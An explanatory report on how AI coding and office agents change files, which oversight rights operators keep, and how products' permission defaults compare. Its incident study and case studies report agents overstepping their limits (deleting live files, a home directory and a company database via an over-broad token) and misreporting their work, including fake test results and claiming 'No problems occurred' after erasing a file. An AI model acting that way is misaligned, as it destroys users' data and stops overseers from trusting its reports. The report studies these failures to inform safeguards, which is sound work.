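# Human oversight of workplace AI agents that can change files: what control rights operators should retain

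## How an AI agent changes files, and who is in charge of it

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by taking actions on a computer, usually many in a row. If an agent misreads a request, a folder may go missing, whereas a chatbot that misreads a question only gives a bad answer. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that operate ordinary software, argues that an agent's reliability therefore depends as much on permissions, tools and supervision as on the model.

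The best-known agents help programmers. Claude Code (from Anthropic), Codex (OpenAI), Cursor and Gemini CLI (Google) can all work directly on the programmer's machine. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a study of how such agents misuse files, reports that they have millions of users. Similar agents do data analysis, system administration and everyday office work. Most of the public documentation covers the coding products, but agents change spreadsheets through the same mechanism as source code.

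### One request, from start to finish

A language model only produces text, so it cannot open a file itself. A second program, called the harness, sends the model a list of available tools, reads the model's output, and carries out any tool calls it finds there. A tool call is a short structured message that names a tool and supplies its inputs. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for OpenAI's agent, and Anthropic describes a nearly identical one for Claude Code.

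Take an operator, meaning the person who sets the agent to work on a machine and oversees it. The operator opens the agent in a project folder and types "tidy this project folder". A plausible run goes like this:

1. The harness sends the model the request, together with general instructions and descriptions of the tools. The model answers with a tool call: list the files here.
2. The harness checks the call against its permission rules. Listing files changes nothing, so the harness runs it without asking and adds the list to the conversation.
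3. The harness queries the model again, now with the list included. The model asks to read two documents that look like duplicates, and then to edit the project's index so that it mentions only one of them. Each call passes through the same check, and each result goes back to the model.
4. The model requests a shell command, a line of text that can run any program on the machine. This one moves last year's spreadsheets into a folder called "archive". No rule allows it in advance, so the harness holds the command and puts a question to the operator.
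5. The operator says yes. The command runs and its output returns to the model.
6. The model replies with ordinary text ("I've tidied the folder and archived the old spreadsheets") and no tool call. The harness treats a reply without a call as the end of the job, and control goes back to the operator.

In real jobs, according to Bolin, an agent might make hundreds of tool calls before it produces one closing message. He also points out that the main output is often what the agent wrote or edited on the machine, rather than the message. An operator who reads only the message has not seen those changes.

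The harness's question to the operator is called an approval prompt. In an example Anthropic gives from Claude Code, the prompt shows a description ("Run the test suite"), the command itself (`npm test`) and a few possible answers, including yes, no, and yes with an instruction not to ask again about commands that begin the same way. That last answer creates a standing rule, which is a decision made in advance about a whole class of actions. Claude Code keeps applying this one in later sessions on the same project.

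Standing rules can refuse a call as well as permit it. Claude Code checks first for a rule that refuses the call, then for one that requires asking for approval, then for one that permits it, and applies the first match. A narrow permission therefore cannot override a broad refusal. The model receives the refusal as the result of its call and, according to Anthropic, typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed, so it matters a good deal which other approaches are open.

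### Two routes to a file

In the run above, the agent edited the index with a built-in tool and moved the spreadsheets with a shell command. These two methods give the operator very different amounts of information, although they may look alike because both can produce a yes-or-no prompt.

A call to the built-in editing tool specifies the file, the text to replace, and the new text. The harness performs the edit itself, so before anything changes it can identify the file and apply a rule that covers that file or its folder.

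A shell command specifies only what to run. The operator cannot tell from `mv reports/*.xlsx archive/` how many spreadsheets will move, or whether one of them will overwrite a file of the same name already in the archive. Zhong and colleagues give a more serious example, in which a prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. The harness cannot tell much more than the operator, because it passes the command to another program and does not carry out the file operations itself. It can compare the command's text with a list of patterns, but many different commands delete a file, and one command can do different things depending on its arguments and the environment it runs in.

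Anthropic warns that a rule against editing a file covers Claude Code's own file tools and the common file commands it recognises, but not a script that opens the file directly. An agent could therefore still use a script to change files in a folder where the operator has forbidden edits.

Removing the shell would solve the problem but would also remove most of the agent's usefulness. Built-in tools cover a fixed set of operations, and agents need the shell for everything else, such as running tests, converting formats and installing software. Zhong and colleagues note that some recent designs drop the built-in tools and keep only the shell. According to Chen and colleagues, one command replaces many clicks and is often easier to audit afterwards, but it usually gives the agent more direct authority over files, so each mistake has larger consequences.

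### Whose access the agent uses

Operating systems mostly grant access by user account, so a program that an employee starts can open whatever the employee can. An agent on the employee's machine usually runs this way, with the employee's own privileges. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* states, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." An agent that starts in one project folder may therefore be able to reach personal documents, other projects and stored passwords, even when the request mentions none of them.

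Chen and colleagues distinguish the action the model selects from the permission the system exercises. The model may choose to delete one temporary folder, but the process that runs the command has permission to delete all the operator's folders, and a misplaced character in the command can be enough to make it do so. Agents have already destroyed people's files this way.

Some products narrow an agent's access with a sandbox, an enclosure that limits which files and networks a running program can reach. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* describes an optional sandbox that, by default, lets shell commands write only inside the working folder but read almost everything on the computer, including files that hold login credentials. Microsoft's *Experimental agentic features* describes a Windows feature that gives each agent its own account, separate from the user's, which makes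 it possible to tell the agent's actions from the user's. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) adds that during the preview, Copilot Actions, an agent for everyday tasks, can reach only a limited set of the user's folders, such as Documents, Downloads, Desktop and Pictures. This folder limit protects less than it seems to, because many office workers keep their work in Documents and Desktop.

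### Operator, administrator, supplier

Besides the operator, two other parties have power over the agent. The administrator sets the employer's policy for agents on its machines. The supplier makes the product and chooses its defaults. (Some AI companies use "operator" for a business that deploys their model, which is a different role.)

Administrators can have more control over an agent than its users do. Anthropic lets organisations install managed settings for Claude Code, most of which users cannot override. The University of Vermont tells its staff and students that if the university's settings block access to a path, users cannot restore it. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) describes similar policy controls for IT departments.

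The supplier's power is easier to overlook because it works through default settings that people leave unchanged. Many products edit files without asking unless someone changes a setting. Suppliers can also change the defaults. Claude Code has a permission mode (a setting that decides which actions run at once and which wait for a check) called auto mode, in which a second model reviews most actions in place of the operator. In version 2.1.283, Anthropic made auto mode the built-in starting mode for interactive terminal sessions generally, where earlier versions had done so only on certain subscription plans. For operators on other plans who had relied on the old default, the update changed who reviewed most actions.

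One person can hold several of these roles. A freelancer with a laptop, for example, is both operator and administrator. A more troublesome overlap occurs within the operator's own role. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the user of an agent is also its overseer. Someone who wants a folder tidied also has to judge whether each call the agent makes is safe. These two jobs compete for the person's attention, and the person opened the program only to get the folder tidied.

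### What a control right is

Mitchell and colleagues define human oversight as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does. They summarize the European Union's AI Act as calling for much the same, including the ability to interpret a system's outputs and to reverse or disregard them. For an agent that changes files, these aims amount to six powers.

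Two of the control rights apply before an action. The operator can limit what the agent may touch, and can withhold consent until the harness has shown what is about to run. UT Austin's *Permissions and sandboxing*, a set of lecture slides, reduces every permission system to what the agent can touch and when it must ask. While the agent is working, the operator can stop it, or can override it by replacing its decision with a different one while the job continues. Afterwards, the operator can inspect what actually changed and undo it.

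The timing of control matters because some effects cannot be reversed. An operator can restore an overwritten file if a copy exists, but if the agent has read a password and sent it somewhere, the operator cannot undo the disclosure. Zhong and colleagues conclude that a system has to block such access in advance but can leave most file changes for review at the end. An operator might therefore reasonably require consent for some kinds of action and accept a good undo for others.

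A power of this kind is a control right only if its holder can exercise it without the agent's cooperation. Otherwise it is a courtesy, which lasts as long as the agent understands the request, remembers it and complies. Most products offer both, often side by side and in similar words. In Claude Code the pairs look like this:

| Power | Works without the agent's cooperation | Depends on the agent |
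|---|---|---|
| Limit | The operating system blocks shell commands from writing outside the folder | A written instruction to stay inside the folder |
| Consent | The harness holds a call until the operator answers | The agent asks in conversation because someone told it to |
| Stop | The Escape key cancels the running call | A typed correction, which the model reads once the current calls finish |
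| Override | A refusal of one call, or a new rule that binds from the next call on | A comment with the refusal, proposing something else |
| Inspect | The harness's record of every call and result | The agent's closing summary |
| Undo | The harness restores copies it saved before its editing tools changed a file | A request that the agent put things back |

Even an agent that isn't hostile can be wrong about what it did. In one case that Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent reported "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. An agent can also lose instructions. When a conversation grows too long, Claude Code replaces the older part with a summary, and Anthropic cautions that detailed instructions from early on may be lost. A rule in the harness still applies, because the harness enforces it whatever the model's text contains.

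The distinction also applies to safeguards that look solid. Git, which most programmers use to keep past versions of their work, stores its history in an ordinary folder inside the project. An agent with the operator's privileges can delete that folder, so the operator's ability to restore earlier versions is a courtesy that depends on the agent leaving the folder intact.

### What the rights cost

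Keeping all six rights for every action would take up the operator's time and restrict what the agent can do. Suppose a job takes two hundred tool calls and reading each one properly takes fifteen seconds. Consenting to every call would then take fifty minutes, for work the operator delegated to save time. Limits reduce the agent's autonomy, since a sandbox that keeps it away from private files may also keep it from a file the task needs. Stopping the agent requires somebody to be watching, and inspection takes effort just when the job seems finished. Mitchell and colleagues add that agents produce actions and outputs faster than people can meaningfully review them, so nobody may have the attention to use a right that exists on paper.

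Zhong and colleagues write that frequent approval prompts sacrifice the agent's autonomy, while removing them risks harm. The other five rights involve similar trade-offs, though what is gained and lost differs. Anyone who sets up an agent has to decide which rights are worth their drawbacks, and for which actions.

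## What has gone wrong when agents changed files

Whether each of those rights is worth its drawbacks depends a good deal on how agents fail in practice. Zhong and colleagues made what they call the first systematic study of these failures, using 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files between February 2024 and March 2026.

Most of the reports (205) are GitHub issues, which are public posts where users report faults in a program to its makers. The others come from social media (31), product forums (25), blog posts (18) and the US National Vulnerability Database (11). Claude Code accounts for 97 reports, Codex for 61, Cursor for 37, Gemini for 32, Copilot for 28 and eight other harnesses for the remaining 35. A product with many users and a busy issue page collects more complaints whatever its quality, so these figures don't rank the products by danger.

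The researchers excluded duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They sorted the rest into 158 incidents (confirmed harm), 49 exploits (a demonstrated method of attack) and 83 weaknesses (a flaw with no demonstrated harm). Only a little over half of the collection therefore involves confirmed harm.

The researchers first analysed 100 reports by hand to work out the categories. An AI agent then labelled all 290, which let them compare its labels with their own on the first 100. They also reviewed its output by hand and adjusted the definitions as they went. They don't report how often the agent's labels matched theirs, so a gap of a few percentage points between two categories is weak evidence of a real difference.

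### What happened to the files

The figures on harm cover the 207 incidents and exploits, and each one leaves out reports where the relevant fact is unknown.

Overwriting was the most common kind of misuse, at 44%, followed by deletion at 39% and leaks of secrets such as passwords at 17%. Agents replaced working source code with placeholder stubs, cut files down to zero bytes, or overwrote real data with generated data. Overwriting gets less attention than deletion but is harder to notice, because the file still exists under its old name and a check for missing files won't detect the change.

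In 42% of cases the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on, to system files (15%), the user's own files (14%) or secrets (13%). Agents often have good reason to leave the project, since package managers write to shared folders and programs read settings from the user's home directory. But one agent installing an add-on corrupted a settings file and then deleted it, losing every server configuration and access token in it.

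Agents have also destroyed files in office work. In one report, Anthropic's Cowork agent was handling documents kept in iCloud, which can leave an empty placeholder on the computer while the contents stay online. The agent copied the placeholders and deleted the originals, destroying 110 sensitive legal documents. Another agent, reorganising a teacher's folders, deleted years of teaching materials that it should have archived.

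In roughly four out of five cases where the reports record the agent's reaction, the agent's own account would have given the operator no warning of the harm. The agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of these cases, and recognised the harm and apologised in 21%. In the other 11% it misreported events, for example by claiming to have fixed bugs that were still there, generating fake test results or making up recovery steps. Zhong and colleagues call this lying, though a bug report cannot establish that the agent intended to deceive. The effect on the operator is much the same either way.

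People did better in the recorded cases. Most (83%) noticed the harm immediately, while 10% found out later and 8% stayed unaware. The 83% is probably too high, because people do not report losses they haven't noticed. The cases with an unaware victim are in the collection only because security researchers reported them. Those cases typically involve silent theft of credentials, and no comparable group looks for unnoticed damage to ordinary documents.

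Of the cases with a known outcome, 40% were at least partly unrecoverable. The loss was total in 23% of cases, such as when personal data had no backup, and partial in 17%, such as when the programmer had not yet committed work to Git. Another 29% took substantial effort to repair, and the remaining 31% were easy to repair, often with one Git command. Partly because of this spread, the same researchers later built a file system that holds an agent's changes until the operator accepts them.

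### Where the causes lay

For all 290 reports, Zhong and colleagues assessed whether the model, the harness or the user had contributed to the problem. The model contributed in 168 reports, the harness in 218 and the user in 105. Many reports have more than one cause, so these counts cannot be treated as shares of the blame.

The most common model failure was an action that didn't match what the operator wanted (130 reports). In 76 of these, the model pursued the wrong goal, for example by deleting files it was asked to rename. In 50, it understood the task but went too far. For example, an agent asked to delete only the files it had created deleted all the project's code. When an agent goes beyond what the operator authorised in an attempt to help, the action is called overeager. Such actions are hard to guard against because the agent is doing roughly the right task. Another 27 reports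 involve a mistake in using a tool. In one, the agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory, because "~" also stands for that directory in a shell command.

Models also failed to follow explicit instructions in 56 reports. In 38 reports, the model ignored an instruction that was still in its context. In 28, the instruction had dropped out of a long conversation, a problem that Zhong and colleagues point out a better model alone can't fix. In 21 reports, the model obeyed text that an attacker had planted in a file or web page (prompt injection).

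The harness's count consists of guardrails that failed (147) and policies that were too rigid for the work (130). Guardrails failed most often because a shell command bypassed a rule that covered only the built-in tools. Rigid policies caused harm less directly, when annoyed users switched them off. One Cursor user disabled delete protection so the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

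Seven in ten reports come from issue pages, which exist to collect complaints about the product, so the figure of 218 does not show that harnesses are the main cause. Some of those complaints concern approval prompts that froze the session or kept appearing after the user had turned them off, which are real faults but did not cause anyone to lose a file.

Most of the reports in the "user" category involve people who had let the agent act without asking (80). In another 31, the approval prompt gave people too little information to decide. One developer repeatedly approved the deletion of configuration files without reading the prompts. The name "user" is slightly unfair, because the researchers describe people who would otherwise face hundreds of prompts in a session, and that burden comes from how the product works.

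These numbers don't show how often agents damage or lose files, because nobody counted the sessions in which an agent changed files and nothing went wrong. The risk of losing files could be one in a hundred jobs or one in a million. Dramatic cases are also almost certainly over-represented, since people are more likely to post about a wiped drive than a slightly damaged spreadsheet. The percentages can help operators decide what to protect against, but not how much inconvenience to accept for that protection.

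Counts also leave out how one mistake leads to the next. Four cases from after the study period show more of this sequence, although the evidence that an agent was responsible is much weaker in one of them.

### The live files behind a test copy

In September 2026, a developer posted on Reddit that Claude Code had destroyed most of a project in 103 seconds. The post has since disappeared, and everything known about the case comes from it.

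The project was a collection of software for analysing historical stock-options data. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, the developer told the agent to copy the relevant files, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven repair jobs went smoothly. The eleventh was to rebuild a "mirror", a copy of the project for testing.

TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* recounts that the agent wrote its own cleanup script because the existing build script could not refresh the mirror in place. The mirror contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that look ordinary but lead elsewhere on the disk, in this case to the live files. The agent's script had a safeguard against deleting linked folders, but it covered only the junctions themselves, not the folders nested beneath them. The script went through the junctions and deleted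 live files.

It removed 55,550 files, 48,218 from the live project and 7,332 from the old mirror. In one TechRadar account, the agent had successfully copied the 7,332 files. In the other, they were due for deletion anyway. The live project's loss is the same in both. The deletion also removed most of Git's stored data. Git's index survived, so Git could still list thousands of file names, but it could no longer restore their contents. The developer had no remote copy.

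Afterwards the agent reported the damage itself, in a message that began "Craig — stop and read this." It behaved better than the agents in four-fifths of the cases Zhong and colleagues studied, but its report did not undo the damage to the files.

Commenters on Reddit mostly blamed the developer for having no backup, and the developer admitted to not using GitHub properly. That criticism is fair but incomplete. The developer had given the right instruction, and the agent had apparently tried to protect linked folders, but the developer lacked an enforced limit. If the operating system had prevented the script from writing outside the mirror, the bug would probably have caused an error message. An approval prompt seems less promising, because the operator would have had to spot a mistake about nested folders in a script for cleaning up the mirror, which is what they expected to see.

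### The safety test that deleted a home directory

A month earlier, the developer Sebastien Guillemot had grown tired of agents leaving junk in /tmp, the folder for temporary files. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes what happened next, based on his account.

1. Guillemot asked Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, for a script that would give each agent its own folder inside /tmp and clean it up when the agent had finished. The difficulty was to avoid deleting files still in use.
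2. Fable suggested detecting which agents were still running and delaying the deletion of their folders. Guillemot told it that the resulting code was far too complicated.
3. Fable started a second copy of itself to look for faults in the work. At this point Anthropic's harness judged the script risky and switched to a different model, Opus 5, and then to Opus 4.8.
4. Opus 4.8 ran a test to confirm that the script would refuse to delete /tmp or the home directory. The check worked, and correctly identified both as dangerous targets.
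5. The test then cleaned up after itself. The cleanup step used the same variable name as the test, and a variable is just a label for a stored value. The value in this case was the location of the home directory, so the cleanup deleted it.

Guillemot stopped the process too late to prevent data loss. He had no daily backup, but he reconstructed most of his data from Git, session logs and other traces.

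Tom's Hardware suggests that the switch of models contributed, arguing that Fable is better at programming and might have caught the reused name. This is a guess, since nobody has reported running the same test with Fable. The switch matters because the supplier's harness replaced the model in the middle of a job it had classified as risky, and the job then continued with full access to the operator's files. If the concern was justified, pausing the job or confining the test to a disposable folder would have addressed it more directly.

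The right to stop an agent also protects less here than it seems to, because a deletion command runs faster than a person can read the screen. Guillemot was watching and did intervene, which puts him in a better position than many operators, including the researcher whose agent kept deleting her email after she had told it to stop.

### PocketOS and the token that opened too much

PocketOS makes software that rental companies use for reservations and customer records. In April 2026 it lost its database within seconds, according to its founder, Jer Crane, as reported by the technology news site Techzine.

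An agent running in Cursor with an Anthropic model was working on a task in PocketOS's test environment when it ran into a problem with credentials. Nobody told it to solve the problem by touching the company's storage, but it looked for a solution on its own and used an API token, a kind of password for programs. PocketOS had intended the token for a limited function, but it carried broad permissions on Railway, the cloud platform that hosted PocketOS's systems.

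The agent sent a single request that deleted a storage volume. Railway did not ask for confirmation, and nothing at the storage level separated the test environment from the one customers relied on. The backups were on the same volume, so they were deleted too, and the most recent remaining restore point was months old. PocketOS's customers were missing recent bookings, and the disruption lasted for hours. Staff had to reconstruct records by hand, and some of the data from those months was never recovered.

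The agent later wrote that it had assumed things without checking and had taken a destructive step that nobody requested. Such statements are poor evidence of what went wrong, though people tend to quote them, because the model writes them after the fact and under questioning. The token is better evidence because the agent needed access to do damage, and a credential for a minor job gave it enough to delete the company's data.

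This case also shows the limits of file permissions. A sandbox that confined the agent to one folder on the developer's laptop would not have protected Railway's storage as long as the agent could read the token and reach the network. The restriction had to be placed on the token or at Railway.

### The television season, and a disputed culprit

The fourth case is the best known and the least certain. Örn (2026), in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*, summarises the original report in the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet. According to Aftonbladet's unnamed sources, the company producing *The Challenge*, a reality competition for the Swedish channel TV4, gave an AI agent access to the server that held the finished season. The agent then reportedly deleted the whole project permanently, and several hundred days of work were lost.

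TV4's response changed during that day, 14 October 2026, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*. TV4 first confirmed a technical failure and said it knew nothing about an AI agent. Its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then said that this was not a case of an agent acting independently, and that the main problem was a failed backup at Mastiff, the production company. At about three in the afternoon, TV4 announced that its investigation had found that the cause was "the human factor" at Mastiff, not AI. Mastiff's chief executive declined to comment.

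In Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent*, Lindqvist stops short of ruling out AI, but TV4's final statement ruled it out. Both accounts could describe an employee who gave an agent far too much access, with one blaming "the human factor" and the other a rogue agent. No one has published evidence for that reading, however, and TV4 has kept the details of its investigation private. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* notes that nobody has reported what the supposed agent was meant to do. Until someone produces a log, the case should not count as an agent incident.

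TV4 does accept that the edited season is gone, the backup failed and the raw footage survived. Editors will have to edit the season again from the start, and the premiere has moved from 22 November to some time in 2027.

### Which rights failed

| Case | Right that was missing or failed | Who says an agent did it |
|---|---|---|
| Project files, September 2026 | Limit: only an instruction protected the live files. Undo: Git's data was within the script's reach | The developer, in a post now deleted |
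| Home directory, August 2026 | Limit: the test could delete real files. Stop: it came too late. Undo: no daily backup | The developer |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Limit: the token allowed too much. Consent: no confirmation step. Undo: backups sat on the same volume | The founder |
| Television season, October 2026 | Undo: the backup failed. Whether any other right failed is unknown | Unnamed sources; TV4 denies it |

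Undo appears in every row, partly because of how cases reach the press. A deletion that somebody reverses in ten minutes is unlikely to make the news, and nearly a third of the harmful cases with a known outcome in Zhong and colleagues' study were easy to repair. But the press coverage does show one reason recovery fails even for people who had taken some precautions. Both the September developer and PocketOS had saved earlier versions of their work, but in a place where the same deletion could destroy them.

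## Whether an agent can change files without consent

In several widely used products, an agent can change files without consent if someone has chosen a setting that allows it or kept the supplier's default. Most of these products allow this only in the folder where the agent is working, and involve a person or a second model when the agent tries to go further, but that folder usually contains the operator's work.

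Zhong and colleagues compared how six harnesses handle edits made with their built-in tools. Codex, Cursor and OpenCode allowed every edit inside the project, while Claude Code, Gemini CLI and VS Code's Copilot asked first. Anthropic has since changed Claude Code's default, so the products that ask first are probably now in the minority.

### Claude Code's new default

An operator can switch between Claude Code's permission modes with a keystroke. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks for approval before most edits, shell commands and network use. "Accept edits" mode lets the agent create and edit files in the working folder without asking. It also allows several common shell commands there, including the file-deletion command `rm`. Plan mode normally blocks edits until the operator approves a written plan, and bypass mode runs almost everything without asking. In auto mode, a second model, called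 the classifier, reviews actions.

Anthropic made auto mode the default in steps. It first announced, in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), that new sessions for individual and team subscribers would start in auto mode from 14 August. Enterprise customers and people who reach Claude through a cloud provider kept the old default at first. Version 2.1.283 extended the change to the remaining plans and providers. It came out between 26 August and 12 November, because Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, checked version 2.1.246 on the first date and version 2.1.322 on the second. On 22 October, Anthropic added that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps the following week, again for individual and team subscribers first.

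Anthropic shows users a notice once, at the top of the first terminal session that starts in auto mode by default. Operators who had already set a different default keep it, although Claude Code may ask them once whether they want to switch. Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy rules still start in Manual mode.

"Auto mode" might suggest that a model examines every change, but it doesn't. According to Anthropic, the harness handles each action in this order:

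1. It applies the operator's own rules, if any match.
2. It runs read-only actions and file edits inside the working folder at once.
3. It sends nearly everything else to the classifier.

An ordinary edit to a project file therefore runs without a person or a model checking it first. The main exceptions are edits to "protected paths", such as Git's data folder and the shell's start-up files, which go to the classifier. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that skipping the check for ordinary edits avoids delaying routine coding, and that operators can review those edits through version control.

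This is a good reason if the folder is under version control and the operator has committed recent work, but the rule applies regardless. The rule also treats similar losses differently. If a shell command would irreversibly destroy a file that existed before the session, the classifier blocks it by default. If the agent uses a built-in tool to replace the whole contents of the same file, the call never reaches the classifier. Yet overwriting was the most common misuse in Zhong and colleagues' reports.

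### Cursor, Codex and Docker

Cursor has a similar gap by default. In *Agent Security*, Cursor says that agents can modify workspace files without approval, except for configuration files, and that the changes save to disk immediately. If the operator's software reloads changed files automatically, new code may run before the operator has seen it.

*Run Modes* describes several levels of approval in Cursor, but these govern shell commands and calls to outside services. Even the strictest does not make Cursor ask before an edit. On 22 May 2026, Cursor withdrew its "Ask Every Time" mode from new users, who can get the same behaviour by keeping an empty list of approved commands. A week later, it made Auto-review, in which a classifier checks the riskier calls, the recommended default. A separate protection stops the agent from deleting files automatically.

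OpenAI's Codex goes a little further by default. *Agent approvals & security* describes OpenAI's standard preset, which lets Codex edit files and run commands in the working folder without asking but requires approval to edit files elsewhere or use the network. Later OpenAI documentation calls essentially the same arrangement "Ask for approval", which an operator could easily take to mean that Codex asks before changing any file.

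OpenAI adds a precaution that the other suppliers don't describe. When Codex starts, it checks whether the folder is under version control and recommends read-only mode if it isn't. OpenAI thus advises letting the agent edit freely only when the operator has a way to restore the files.

The software company Docker offers sandboxes that can hold coding agents. These sandboxes protect the rest of the computer from the agent, but not the project inside. By default, the agent works on the operator's real files, although the word "sandbox" may suggest that it works on copies. In *Workspace trust*, Docker warns that the agent can create, modify or delete anything in the workspace without prompting and that the changes appear on the operator's machine immediately.

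| Product and setting | Can it change files in the working folder unasked? | What still gets a check | Documentation as of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Manual | No, unless a standing rule permits it | Most edits, commands and network use, by the operator | Anthropic, 24 November 2026 |
| Claude Code, accept edits | Yes, including some deletions | Most other commands and changes elsewhere, by the operator | Anthropic, 24 November 2026 |
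| Claude Code, auto (the default) | Yes, through the editing tools | Most shell commands and changes elsewhere, by a model | Anthropic, 24 November 2026 |
| Claude Code, bypass | Yes | Very little, such as a recognised command to delete the home directory | Anthropic, 24 November 2026 |
| Cursor, Auto-review (recommended) | Yes | Configuration files, by the operator; commands that can't run in its sandbox, by a model | Cursor, 8 September 2026; Cursor, 24 November 2026 |
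| Codex, standard preset | Yes, through edits and commands | Edits elsewhere and network use, by the operator | OpenAI, 7 June 2026; OpenAI, 3 September 2026 |
| Docker sandbox | Yes, including deletions | Nothing inside the workspace | Docker, 11 May 2026 |
| Windows agent workspace | Only after an administrator enables the feature and the user allows access | Access to personal folders, by the user | Microsoft, 26 June 2026 |

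### The Windows dispute

Microsoft's feature is off by default, but it attracted much more public suspicion than the coding products, partly because Microsoft's first account of it contradicted itself. In October 2025, Microsoft promised that an agent would get only the resources, such as local files, that the user explicitly gave it. But in the same announcement, it wrote that the agent would have access to folders such as Documents and Desktop during the preview, and would need the user's authorisation only for data outside them.

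Windows Latest's *Windows 11 AI ask consent to access personal files* reports that the support page was also unclear, since its wording implied that turning on the feature would automatically give agents access to the user's personal folders. After the site pointed this out and asked Microsoft for a statement, Microsoft updated the page on 5 December 2025 to explain that Windows asks for consent by default when an agent requests files in the Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures or Videos folders.

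The update, which people called a clarification, probably also described a change in the product. The consent step applies only to preview builds 26100.7344 and later, so anyone who concluded from the earlier page that agents had automatic access may have been right about earlier builds.

For each agent, the user can now choose "Allow always", "Ask every time" or "Never allow", but the choice covers all six folders together. Someone who wants an agent to sort their Downloads must also give it access to Documents, which may contain contracts. Microsoft also wrote that people can share files with an agent's account as they would with another user of the computer, so a user may be able to refuse access to the six folders and share a single folder instead.

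As of 26 June 2026, Microsoft still described the feature as an experimental preview. Only an administrator can turn it on, and doing so turns it on for every user of the device. The page still included the older sentence saying that Windows grants read and write access to the six folders when the setting is on, along with the newer text about asking for permission. A reader who finds only the older sentence would misunderstand how current builds work.

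### What counts as consent

All these products involve some kind of agreement, but the operator may be agreeing to one edit or to everything an agent does for the next year. Consent in the ordinary sense requires that a person agrees to a particular action beforehand, knows what effect it will have, and can withdraw the agreement.

| Consent to | Given beforehand? | Informed about the effect? | Specific to the action? | Revocable? |
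|---|---|---|---|---|
| One action | Yes | Usually for a built-in edit, often not for a shell command | Yes | Until the action runs |
| A plan | Yes | About the intention, not about each command | To a course of work | Yes, by stopping or changing mode |
| A folder | Yes | No | To a place, not to what happens there | Yes, for later access |
| A session | Yes | No | No | Yes, and it lapses when the session ends |
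| A standing rule | Yes | Only about the action that prompted it | To a class of actions | Yes, if the operator remembers the rule |
| A default never changed | The operator made no decision | Only if they read the notice | No | Yes |

No kind of agreement in the table always meets all four conditions. Approving a single action comes closest, but it falls short when the operator can't tell what the command shown in the prompt will do. Withdrawing consent also affects only future actions, so revoking an agent's access to Documents does not restore files the agent has already deleted there.

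A plan lets the operator correct a misunderstanding before any file changes. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual prompts, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with. When operators approve a plan in Claude Code, they also choose how its execution will be checked. The answer "Yes, and use auto mode" accepts the plan and has the classifier check its execution, while another answer accepts the plan but leaves each edit for the operator to approve. The key combination that normally switches modes also approves the plan if the operator presses it while the question is open.

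Standing rules often start with a single harmless case. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, a user asked Codex to replace a word in a file. Codex showed a dense shell script and included an option not to be asked again about `sed -i`, a command that edits files in place. The user had a reason to approve one replacement, but choosing that option would also have approved later uses of the command on other files.

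Such rules are common and often very broad. According to Anthropic, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule permitting some shell commands; 5% allowed any command outright, and another 43% had rules such as "run anything in Python", which have nearly the same effect in practice. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. These operators did consent, but so broadly that one can infer little about whether they wanted any particular change.

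A supplier can also attach a broad permission to a narrow one. In June 2026, Paul_Boudreaux complained on Cursor's forum, in *Run mode not respected*, that the prompt for approving a command now contained a pre-ticked checkbox labelled "Enable Auto-review". He had chosen to approve commands himself. Clicking "Run" with the checkbox ticked approved the command and changed the mode for all his later work. Cursor's representative replied that the checkbox was an intentional nudge, and conceded that it "isn't clear enough on consent".

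Another user reported in the thread *Cursor Settings > Agents > Run Mode* that the agent had begun running commands without approval and that one of them led to the deletion of a database. He had changed the setting back at least ten times. Cursor again attributed the change to a ticked box, but someone in the thread could not find the box, so it may not explain every unexpected change. Nobody has independently confirmed how the database was lost.

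Cursor defended the nudge by arguing that most people click "Run" without thinking, so Auto-review is safer for them. That may well be true, but it doesn't address consent. The user had chosen to review commands, and Cursor used his approval of one command to reverse that choice. Claude Code offers a similar shortcut in some prompts, but the operator has to select "Yes, and switch to auto mode".

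Defaults raise a related problem, because the operator may never have made a decision. A one-time notice gives people a chance to object. If an operator reads it and stays silent, the supplier can reasonably infer something from that silence, but much less if the operator closed the notice to get on with a job. Claude Code handles silence more cautiously elsewhere. In auto mode, when an agent in a terminal session tries to delete something like the home directory, the harness refuses the command if the operator doesn't answer within two minutes.

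### "Clean up my branches" and "clean up the PR"

Even operators who make a request themselves may authorise less than the agent assumes. Anthropic gives two programming examples in which a damaging action is similar enough to the requested one to be confused with it.

A branch in Git is a separate line of work. Programmers keep local branches on their own machines, often with matching remote branches on a server shared with colleagues. In a case adapted from Anthropic's internal incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the remote branches, selected those whose names matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them.

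Anthropic instructs its classifier that "clean up my branches" does not authorise a batch deletion. This is stricter than ordinary speech, since a person who says it probably expects some branches to be deleted, but the request does not specify which ones. The request plainly covers listing the branches and identifying obsolete ones. It arguably covers deleting local branches the programmer has already merged into the main project, because little would be lost. It does not cover deleting branches on the shared server, which may belong to somebody else, or branches that hold the only copy of unfinished work.

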